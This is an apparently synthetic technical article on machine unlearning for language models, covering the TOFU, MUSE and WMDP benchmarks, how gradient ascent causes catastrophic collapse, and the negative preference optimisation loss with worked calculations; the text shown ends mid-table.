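# Negative preference optimisation for language-model unlearning and the problem of catastrophic collapse

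## What language-model unlearning is and how it is measured

Machine unlearning refers to techniques for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A large language model produces text by predicting one small piece at a time, using billions of numerical parameters set during training. Unlearning adjusts those parameters again so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the chosen text. The simplest technique, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on that text and tends to wreck the model. To address this problem, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a gentler replacement, negative preference optimisation (NPO), in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

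### Why remove data from a finished model

Language models memorise part of their training data. A model may repeat someone's social security number or reproduce pages of a Harry Potter novel, and one trained on enough biology might help someone troubleshoot a biological weapon. Of these concerns, privacy has the longest legal history. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers commonly read this as also covering models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still disputed.

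Removing a training example from a language model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because the example's influence is spread across parameters that nobody can read directly. The sure method is to remove the text from the dataset and train a new model, but this discards all the earlier training and is expensive for a large model. Deletion requests also keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. Under its reading of the GDPR, the company has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot delay the first and handle both in a single run.

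### The retrained model as the standard

The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence should go, and the *retain set* contains the rest. The *reference model*, written π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it was before unlearning. The *retrained model* is what training would have produced without the forget set, and it is the standard that an unlearned model should match. (Usage varies: some authors call the retrained model the "reference model".)

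*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) formally defines unlearning by comparison with retraining on the retain set. Because training involves chance, retraining yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same distribution, and approximate if the two distributions are within a tolerance τ of each other under a stated distance measure. Researchers may choose the measure and apply it to either parameters or behaviour.

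Much of the work on language-model unlearning checks only whether the model still gives the answer, which is easier than checking whether it behaves like a model retrained without the forgotten data. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A retrained model may answer a "forgotten" question correctly because the same fact appears elsewhere in the retain set, or it may make up something plausible because it lacks the information. A model that refuses every question near the topic passes the easier test but behaves nothing like the retrained one. A model can also pass that test after forgetting too little. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to unlearn it. The model could stop reproducing those solutions but keep the general skill it gained from them.

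The weaker goal of suppressing outputs has a fair defence. If the worry is that users will extract a private address, it may be enough that the model doesn't reveal it, and few developers will retrain a huge model just to check their work. Yoon and colleagues accept both points and ask only that researchers state which goal they are pursuing. Zhang and colleagues intend NPO to approximate the retrained model, but it works by lowering the probability of particular answers, so Yoon and colleagues class it, with gradient ascent, as output suppression. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest of its three levels of forgetting, where the knowledge may survive in the parameters and return under adversarial prompting.

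### Probability, loss, gradient and divergence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question x and the part of the answer written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely, so researchers work with the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, the log-probability is ln 0.36, or about −1.02.

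*Cross-entropy loss* is the same number with the sign reversed, 1.02. An answer with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Some authors divide the loss by the number of tokens (0.34 per token in the example), and others use the sum, which gives long answers more weight.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe unlearning in general as minimising a forget loss plus λ times a *retain loss*. The retain loss is usually cross-entropy on the retain set, the same kind of loss that ordinary training lowers, and λ sets its weight.

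The *gradient* measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training uses it to set the direction of each step. Suppose a toy model has one parameter, θ, and gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient of the loss is −0.5. Ordinary training moves θ against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability rises to about 0.512. Gradient ascent moves θ with the gradient, to −0.05, which lowers the probability to about 0.488.

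*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, weight it by the first distribution's probability, and add the results. Suppose one model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction it is about 0.37, so the order matters. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Zhang and colleagues use KL divergence to track how far unlearning has moved a model from the reference model.

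### TOFU

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires doing the retraining, which is rarely possible for a commercial language model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented data. Its dataset, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs, using details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs that the researchers had fixed beforehand. They fixed these details because in a first attempt GPT-4 had given many of the books titles about tides and whispers.

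Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned two existing models, training them a little further on all 4,000 pairs. Producing a retrained model takes only one more run of this kind, with some authors left out. The benchmark has three tasks, in which a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total), covering 40, 200 or 400 questions. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is limited because the facts enter during a short fine-tuning stage, whereas much of what people want removed from real models went in during the much larger first stage of training.

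*Forget quality* is based on the truth ratio. Each question in the forget set has a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one wrong answer is that Montenegro writes romance. The truth ratio is the average probability the model gives the wrong answers divided by the probability it gives the paraphrase, after a correction for length. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no information about Montenegro should have a ratio closer to 1.

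The unlearned model and the retrained model each produce a set of truth ratios, one per question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. The usual threshold for passing is 0.05, above which the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

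A pass does not prove that there is no difference, because the test may have failed to detect one. Passing also gets harder as the number of questions grows. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality as 2 exp(−nD²) for n questions and a gap of D. With a gap of 0.2, forget quality is about 0.40 on the 1% task, a comfortable pass, but about 0.0000002 on the 10% task. The effect appears even before unlearning. For a small Llama model in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the starting forget quality is around 10⁻²¹ on the 10% task, 10⁻¹² on the 5% task and 10⁻³ on the 1% task. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and passing the 1% task is rather weak evidence of unlearning.

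The measurement also depends on which answers are scored. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a model whose forget quality had improved while it still recited the original answers word for word, because the test scores only paraphrases. They propose sampling fresh answers from both the unlearned and the retrained model and adding the KL divergences between the two models in each direction.

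Still, the truth ratio does detect knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on 30 models trained with the target facts and 30 trained without them. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was much less reliable when they retrained unlearned models on the forgotten facts, scoring 0.43 out of 1 for robustness.

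*Model utility* measures how well the model retains what it should have kept. It uses three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set, about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Each set is scored from 0 to 1 on the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one (ROUGE), and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of all nine scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

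The two measures should be read together. A model that produces gibberish may give correct and incorrect answers equally tiny probabilities, and can then match the retrained model's truth ratios by accident. Maini and colleagues rely on low model utility to expose such cases. This works if the model produces gibberish on all prompts, but model utility excludes the forget set, so it can miss a model that breaks down only when asked about forgotten authors. Later evaluations, such as the one in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), add a fluency score that uses a classifier to penalise gibberish on those prompts.

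### MUSE and WMDP

Dorna and colleagues count TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and used unlearning benchmarks. MUSE uses real text, and one half consists of BBC news articles. In the other half, the forget set is the Harry Potter books and the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about them, so the model has to forget the novels but keep the facts about them.

Lee and colleagues define six criteria, three of which concern forgetting. To test verbatim memory, they prompt the model with the opening of a passage and measure how closely its continuation matches the original. To test knowledge memory, they compare its answers to questions about the text with the true answers. Lower is better on both scores, which makes them tests of silence in Yoon and colleagues' sense. The three criteria that don't concern forgetting are utility on the retain set, how well a method handles larger forget sets,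 and how well it handles successive unlearning requests.

Privacy leakage, the third forgetting criterion, does use the retrained model. It uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's loss on a text whether that text was in the training data. Lee and colleagues measure the attack's AUC on the unlearned model at telling forget-set texts from texts the model never trained on. They subtract the retrained model's AUC and divide the difference by the retrained model's AUC. A score of zero is ideal. If the retrained AUC is 0.5, an unlearned AUC of 0.1 gives −0.8, which means the loss on the forgotten text is still low enough to suggest that the model trained on it. An unlearned AUC of 0.9 gives +0.8, which means the loss is so abnormally high that it reveals the deletion. A test that counts only wrong answers would reward this excessive forgetting.

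The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests for hazardous knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so guessing scores about 25%. The paper describes the aim as reducing accuracy on these questions while preserving scores on general tests such as MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects. WMDP does not specify which training documents the model should forget, and it has no retrained model for comparison. A good result shows that a capability has weakened, which is not equivalent to a good result on TOFU.

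### Collapse and collateral damage

Unlearning can make a model lose neighbouring abilities or produce gibberish, and papers often fail to distinguish these two harms. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), for instance, discusses both as "catastrophic collapse".

*Catastrophic collapse* is a rapid loss of general ability. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term after seeing that, under gradient ascent, model utility fell quickly to zero, forget quality rose briefly and then fell, and the output stopped making sense. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, one collapsing model answered a question about an author's future plans with text that ended in "running running running".

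A model with *collateral damage* still writes fluent sentences and answers most questions, but it has lost knowledge that it should have kept, usually knowledge close to the forget set. Maini and colleagues give the example of a model that unlearns invented biographies and then gets biographical questions about Barack Obama wrong. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) shows the same pattern inside the retain set, where examples whose internal representations lie nearer to the forget set deteriorate more. Damage can also reach distant domains, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) treats this separately from damage within the same domain. Knowledge that the retrained model also lacks does not count as damage, because its loss is the result of removing the data.

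Model utility alone does not distinguish the two failures. A model that scores 0.3 on all nine measures has a utility of 0.3. A model that scores 0.8 on the six measures for real authors and world facts, and 0.13 on the three for retained authors, also has a utility of about 0.3. The first model has declined on every measure and may be close to collapse. The second has lost most of its information about the retained authors, who are nearest to the forget set, and this loss is visible only in the separate scores.

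## How gradient ascent causes collapse

Gradient ascent raises the cross-entropy loss, −log π(y|x), on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues give the usual rationale: training pushed the loss on these examples down, so pushing it back up should roughly undo their influence and leave something close to a model trained on the retain set alone.

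Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied this idea to 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised. After forgetting 32 passages at once, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, dropped only from 52.3% to 51.9% on the average of nine benchmarks. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, did much worse, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once caused substantial damage at every size, although splitting the passages into four groups and unlearning one group at a time avoided most of it.

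Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent against harmful answers. They argued that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate gradient ascent, which would be too disruptive for a small classifier. But in their test on OPT-1.3B, after about 1,000 batches of plain ascent, the model no longer gave harmful answers and also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer" over and over.

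One problem is that gradient ascent does not reverse training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that a trained model is not a sum of separate contributions from each example. Each training step depends on where the earlier steps left the parameters, so ascent from the finished model does not retrace the path taken during training.

Gradient ascent also has no built-in stopping point. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on the 5% TOFU task, the original model gives the forget-set answers an average per-token probability of 0.99, and the retrained model gives them 0.15, which correspond to losses of roughly 0.01 and 1.9. A true reversal would raise the loss to about 1.9 and stop, but nothing in L_GA stops the ascent there.

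### Why the updates do not slow down

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to produce probabilities. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that ascent can therefore always raise the loss further, either by lowering the target token's logit or by raising the others. A user would not notice a token's probability falling from 0.001 to 0.000001, but this raises the loss by 6.9, as much as a fall from 1 to 0.001.

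An unbounded loss would do little harm if the steps shrank along the way. Zhang and colleagues show why they don't, using a simple classifier in which the logit for class y is the product of a weight vector θ_y and the input x. If p is the probability of the correct class y, the gradient of L_GA with respect to θ_y is

(1 − p)x

Ordinary training has the same gradient with the opposite sign, and it settles because the factor 1 − p approaches 0 as p approaches 1. Under gradient ascent, p approaches 0, so the factor approaches 1. The gradient is therefore largest, close to the constant x, on examples the model has already forgotten, which least need further updates.

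In the one-parameter model from the previous section, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a step size of 0.1, if ordinary training has reached θ = 5, where p is 0.993, another 1,000 steps raise θ only to about 5.5. If ascent has reached θ = −5, where p is 0.007 and the model has almost stopped giving the answer, another 1,000 steps take θ to about −105 and p below 10⁻⁴⁵. Under ascent, θ moves at a nearly constant speed, so its distance from the start grows linearly with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate for logistic regression.

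This drift reaches other inputs because they share the same weights. Each step changes θ_y by about −0.1x, which changes the logit for y on another input x′ by −0.1 times the dot product of x and x′. Unless that product is zero, the other input's logit keeps shifting by the same amount at every step. (Later work attributes part of the damage to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets.)

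The same factor, 1 − p, appears for every token that a language model has to forget. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps of plain gradient ascent, and model utility was 0.000 at the checkpoint tested.

### Growing weights in a deep network

A language model has many layers, and Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, ask what ascent does to them. Their argument starts from the loss on a target token y, written in terms of the logits z:

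loss = log(1 + sum over other tokens j of e^(z_j − z_y))

The cross-entropy loss on a target token can grow without limit only if the gap between some other token's logit and the target's does too, so the logits must become arbitrarily large in magnitude.

The final layer produces the logits by multiplying a weight matrix W by the activations, which are the previous layer's outputs. If the activations are bounded, W has to grow without limit. Garg and colleagues consider bounded activations the usual case, since most models normalise them. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient on W becomes arbitrarily large at some steps instead, because it is the product of the activations and a logit gradient that does not approach zero.

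Large weights in the final layer can then destabilise the layers before it. The gradient that reaches an earlier layer is multiplied by the weights of the later layers, so it grows as they grow. In a deep network, the drift may therefore accelerate rather than continue at a constant speed.

These results describe a limit that no real run reaches. They cover feedforward layers under pure ascent and assume that the loss goes to infinity. The theorem about earlier layers also has a gap. It assumes that a certain product of layer derivatives is positive at every step, but the proof needs the product to stay above some fixed positive level. Otherwise the product could shrink fast enough to cancel the growth in the weights.

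The experiments support the general picture better than the last theorem does. Garg and colleagues unlearned 10% of TOFU from Phi-1.5 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. Gradient norms reached 10⁵ within 1,000 iterations, even with a retain loss. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the steps do not grow in proportion to the gradients. The analysis led them to propose bounded adapters.

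### What collapse looks like

The brief rise in forget quality that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU fits this account, in which gradient ascent first moves the model towards the retrained one and then past it. The KL divergence from the original model climbs steeply before the model starts to produce gibberish. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that this gibberish is typically a single token repeated many times.

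*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a more extreme measurement by Pang and colleagues, in which the perplexity of OPT-2.7B reached about 10⁷¹ after plain gradient ascent on Harry Potter text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000. The collapsed model scored far worse because it put almost all its probability on wrong tokens.

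Fan and colleagues report the end state for Llama-2-7B-chat on the 5% task, averaged over five trials. The last three columns show ROUGE scores.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.87 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
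| GradDiff | 3.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Gradient ascent destroys the model and still fails the forget quality test by a wide margin. The test compares the model's full distribution of truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's, and the two remain far apart even though both average 0.66. Comparing only the averages would have made gradient ascent look successful.

### Adding a retain loss

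The GradDiff row comes from *gradient difference*, which adds a retain loss to the gradient-ascent loss:

L_GradDiff(θ) = L_GA(θ) + λ × average over the retain set of −log π_θ(y|x)

On this task the added term prevents total collapse, and utility falls only from 0.62 to 0.56. The collateral damage is greater than that drop suggests. The model answers questions about world facts almost as well as before, but its score on the retained fictitious authors falls by more than half. Forgetting hardly improves, since by the approximation 2 exp(−nD²), both methods' p-values correspond to a gap of about 0.32 from the retrained model's distribution.

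The retain loss does not always prevent collapse either. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, Fan and colleagues found that GradDiff reduced the score for retained knowledge from 67.01 to 0.13. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes the retain term as a counterweight that holds GradDiff at a stationary point, where the forget and retain gradients balance, but Garg and colleagues saw gradients explode despite the retain term. These findings are compatible if the balance depends on the setting, as it does in one simple case.

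*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) analyses GradDiff for linear regression with squared loss. The objective is the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, so ρ plays the role of 1/λ. The retain loss curves upwards and the subtracted forget loss curves downwards, so the objective has a lowest point only if the upward curvature is stronger in every direction.

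For a single forget example, the condition for a minimum is ρk < 1, where k measures how distinctive the example is once the model has fitted the retain data. When the condition holds, GradDiff's error on the forgotten example is the retrained model's error divided by (1 − ρk). If k = 0.5 and the retrained model's error is 1, GradDiff's error is 2 at ρ = 1 and 10 at ρ = 1.8, and at ρ = 2 there is no minimum. GradDiff reproduces the retrained model only at ρ = 0, which means no ascent. This example is a linear regression, not a language model, but it shows that GradDiff can converge to a solution that differs from the retrained model.

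### Why early stopping is a poor remedy

If gradient ascent passes near the retrained model on its way to collapse, a developer could try to stop it there. Jang and colleagues did roughly this, ending each run when the model reproduced the target passages no better than it reproduced unseen text on average. The results above suggest that this rule works for a few dozen memorised passages and a fairly large model.

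The best time to stop varies a great deal. When Jang and colleagues unlearned single passages, their runs ended at different times. They also ran unlearning on GPT-Neo 1.3B for a fixed ten epochs (passes through the data), using eight passages from each of several sources. On patent documents, the extraction score fell to zero, but average benchmark accuracy dropped by 4.5 points. On legal opinions, ten epochs were too few, and the extraction score was still 12.1%, well above the 5.68% at which they counted text as forgotten. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no discernible pattern in the best stopping time on TOFU.

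The window can also be narrow. On TOFU's 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks there was no window, because forget quality never reached 0.05 in Zhang and colleagues' runs. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tested Qwen-7B on strings planted in its training data. At the smallest unlearning budget, 100, the model still recalled about 87% of them. At the next budget tested, 400, it scored zero on all 360 probes, including ordinary questions.

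The forget loss gives little guidance on when to stop training. Yao and colleagues found that it had passed 60, a very high value, after about 200 batches, while OPT-1.3B was still producing harmful answers. They had to continue to about 1,000 batches to suppress those answers, and by then the model had also lost the ability to give ordinary ones.

Even the retrained model's loss would not be a safe target. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and used several methods to make them forget one digit. At the same forget loss as the retrained network, the methods produced outputs that differed substantially from the retrained network's and from one another. Such differences are easy to miss in an average. Two answers meant to be forgotten, with losses of 0.1 and 3.9, have the same mean loss as two with losses of 2 each, but the model still gives the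 answer with a loss of 0.1 a probability of 0.9.

Published scores can make it look easier than it is to stop gradient ascent at the right point. Garg and colleagues note that the gradient-ascent baselines on TOFU depend on early stopping and on choosing the best checkpoint afterwards. For example, Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the epoch with its highest forget quality. Finding that epoch requires comparison with a model retrained without the forget data, and a developer who had that model would have no need for unlearning.

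## The negative preference optimisation loss

Gradient ascent ruins a model because its steps do not shrink once the model has forgotten an answer. NPO multiplies each step by a weight that falls as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues took this weight from preference learning, a set of methods for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer.

### Learning from pairs of answers

In preference learning, a model writes two answers to the same prompt x, and a person picks the better one. Usually, y_w denotes the preferred answer (the "winner") and y_l the rejected one (the "loser"). The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict the person's choices by giving each answer a score r(x, y). They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty on its KL divergence from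 the reference model.

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers y_w as

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Scores of 3 and 2 give σ(1), or about 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability, because only the difference counts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The second stage of RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and for any reward function the best possible model has a known form:

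π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability then contains nothing but two language models, and developers can train one of them on people's choices directly. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss is the cross-entropy loss on those choices:

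L_DPO(θ) = − average over pairs of log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is the frozen reference model, and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. Each logarithm inside the brackets is a *log-ratio*, which is zero if the answer is as likely as it was before training and negative if it has become less likely.

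Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on each pair is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to 5 and lowers the rejected answer's to −5. The difference is 10, which multiplied by β gives 1, so the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31.

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The factor σ(β × the rejected answer's log-ratio − β × the preferred answer's log-ratio) scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in the example, and it approaches zero as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises further above the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this factor can make a language model degenerate. Experience with gradient ascent would suggest this result, because the part of the update that lowers the log-probability of y_l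 is gradient ascent on the rejected answers.

### Dropping the preferred answer

An unlearning request supplies only half of a pair. The forget set contains a question and an answer to suppress, with no better answer beside it. Zhang and colleagues treat the forget-set answer as y_l and delete the term for y_w. Writing R for the log-ratio of the forget-set answer,

R = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

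the NPO loss is

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(−βR)

Because σ(−t) equals 1/(1 + e^t), and e^(βR) equals (π_θ/π_ref)^β, the same loss has a second form:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

The factor 2/β only scales the loss. Dividing by β keeps the gradient from vanishing when β is small, and the 2 makes NPO's first step the same size as a gradient-ascent step.

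Deleting the y_w term has the same effect as setting it to zero, so NPO is DPO with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability never changes. But DPO's justification no longer applies. In DPO, Z(x) cancels because there are two answers to the same prompt. With one answer it does not cancel, and NPO leaves it out. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as heuristic. Minimising the NPO loss does not fit a model of anyone's preferences, so the case for NPO has to rest on how the loss behaves in training.

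One improvement over gradient ascent is that the NPO loss can never fall below zero. In the second form, the ratio (π_θ/π_ref)^β is always positive, so the logarithm is too. As the probability of the answer approaches zero, the NPO loss also approaches zero, while the gradient-ascent loss, log π_θ(y|x), falls to minus infinity. The NPO loss starts at (2 log 2)/β on every example, which is 13.86 when β is 0.1, so forgetting can lower the loss on an example by at most that amount.

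### The adaptive weight

The previous section showed that an unbounded loss does little harm if the steps shrink, so the gradient matters more than the bound. Differentiating (2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)) with respect to R gives

W = 2e^(βR) / (1 + e^(βR)) = 2π_θ(y|x)^β / (π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β)

The reference model is frozen, so R changes only through log π_θ(y|x), and the chain rule gives

gradient of L_NPO = average over the forget set of W × gradient of log π_θ(y|x)

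Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. In NPO, W is the *adaptive weight*, which equals 1 when R is zero and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It exceeds 1, up to a limit of 2, only if the answer has become more likely. Every example starts with R at zero, so the first step of NPO is a gradient-ascent step.

With β at 0.1, the two methods compare as follows for a single answer.

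| Log-ratio R | Probability relative to the start | NPO weight | NPO loss | Gradient-ascent weight | Change in gradient-ascent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.86 | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.54 | 6.27 | 1 | −10 |
| −50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 | 0.13 | 1 | −50 |

In the middle row, βR is −1 and e^(−1) is 0.368, so the weight is 2 × 0.368/1.368 = 0.54 and the loss is 20 × log 1.368 = 6.27. In the last row, gradient ascent still updates the model at full strength against an answer it will never produce again, while NPO does so at about one-eightieth of that strength.

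The probabilities in the table look extreme because they are for whole answers. In an answer of 50 tokens, a log-ratio of −10 is an average of −0.2 per token, which leaves each token about 82% as likely as before. A log-ratio of −50 leaves each token about 37% as likely. NPO calculates one weight for the whole answer and applies it to every token.

The inverse temperature β determines how much the model must forget before the weight W falls. W reaches one half when βR is −log 3, or about −1.1, which corresponds to a log-ratio R of −1.1 if β is 1, −11 if β is 0.1, and −110 if β is 0.01.

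This formula does not include the retrained model, so NPO, like gradient ascent, does not specify where training should stop. By Fan and colleagues' figures for TOFU, the retrained model's loss on forget-set answers is about 1.89 per token higher than the original model's, so matching it on a 50-token answer would require a log-ratio of about −94. At that point the NPO weight is about 0.00016 if β is 0.1, so the updates nearly stop before the answer reaches the target. If β is 0.01, the weight is still 0.56, and training would push the answer's log-ratio well past the target. Whether NPO stops near the retrained model therefore depends on the choice of β and the length of the run.

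In a run of about 60 steps to unlearn 5% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B, Wang, Zhou and colleagues saw the average weight drop rapidly from 1 to 0. They also found that NPO's effects on the model were smaller and settled sooner at larger values of β, while NPO behaved more like gradient ascent at smaller values. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports that on the same task the average weight was close to zero shortly after the first epoch, and that neither the loss nor the amount of extractable text changed much after that. The paper describes the weight as a form of early stopping that may leave unlearning incomplete.

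The adaptive weight acts like early stopping, but it applies to each example separately. A developer who stops gradient ascent by hand stops it for every example at once, although some answers became unlikely long before and others have barely changed in probability. With the adaptive weight, an example whose answer quickly becomes unlikely drops out of training, while one whose answer is slow to change keeps nearly its full weight. The weight depends only on the example's own log-ratio, though, so it doesn't account for the damage an update does to anything else.

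The NPO loss also doesn't specify what the model should say in place of the forgotten answer. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why training a model away from chosen outputs is hard to analyse: the plain loss has no lower bound, and it has no target. NPO adds a lower bound but still has no target. Because probabilities sum to 1, any probability the forgotten answer loses must go to other answers, but the loss doesn't specify which ones.

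To find out whether the probability nevertheless moves in a consistent direction, they used NPO to unlearn 5% of TOFU from two small Llama models, saving a checkpoint every ten steps. They then collected answers from each finished model and measured whether the NPO gradient at each checkpoint pointed in a direction that would make those answers more likely. It did throughout training. NPO therefore seems to move steadily towards some set of replacement answers. But the test takes those answers from the end of training, so it cannot show that they resemble the retrained model's answers.

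### Gradient ascent as a limiting case

As β approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this for both the loss and the gradient.

For small β, e^(βR) is approximately 1 + βR. Then

log(1 + e^(βR)) ≈ log(2 + βR) = log 2 + log(1 + βR/2) ≈ log 2 + βR/2

Multiplying by 2/β gives

NPO loss on one example ≈ (2 log 2)/β + R

The errors in these approximations are of order β², so they are of order β after the multiplication and disappear in the limit. The first term grows without bound as β shrinks, but it does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on training. The second term is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and log π_ref(y|x) does not depend on θ either. This leaves log π_θ(y|x), the gradient-ascent loss.

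The gradient is simpler still. As β approaches zero, e^(βR) approaches 1, so W = 2e^(βR)/(1 + e^(βR)) approaches 2/2 = 1.

For an answer with a log-ratio of −10, the weight is 0.54 when β is 0.1, 0.95 when β is 0.01 and 0.995 when β is 0.001. The weight approaches 1 as β approaches zero if the log-ratio is fixed, but the log-ratio keeps falling during training. At any β above zero, an answer's weight will approach zero once its log-ratio falls far enough below −1/β. With a small β, training therefore stays close to pure gradient ascent for a long time before it slows, and the model may collapse before then.

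### How fast the parameters move

The one-parameter model from the earlier sections illustrates the difference in speed. Suppose the reference model has θ = 5, and unlearning has again brought θ down to −5 and continues with a step size of 0.1. The table gives the value that θ reaches.

| Further steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −105 | −29.5 | −5.85 |
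| 10,000 | −1,005 | −52.8 | −7.68 |
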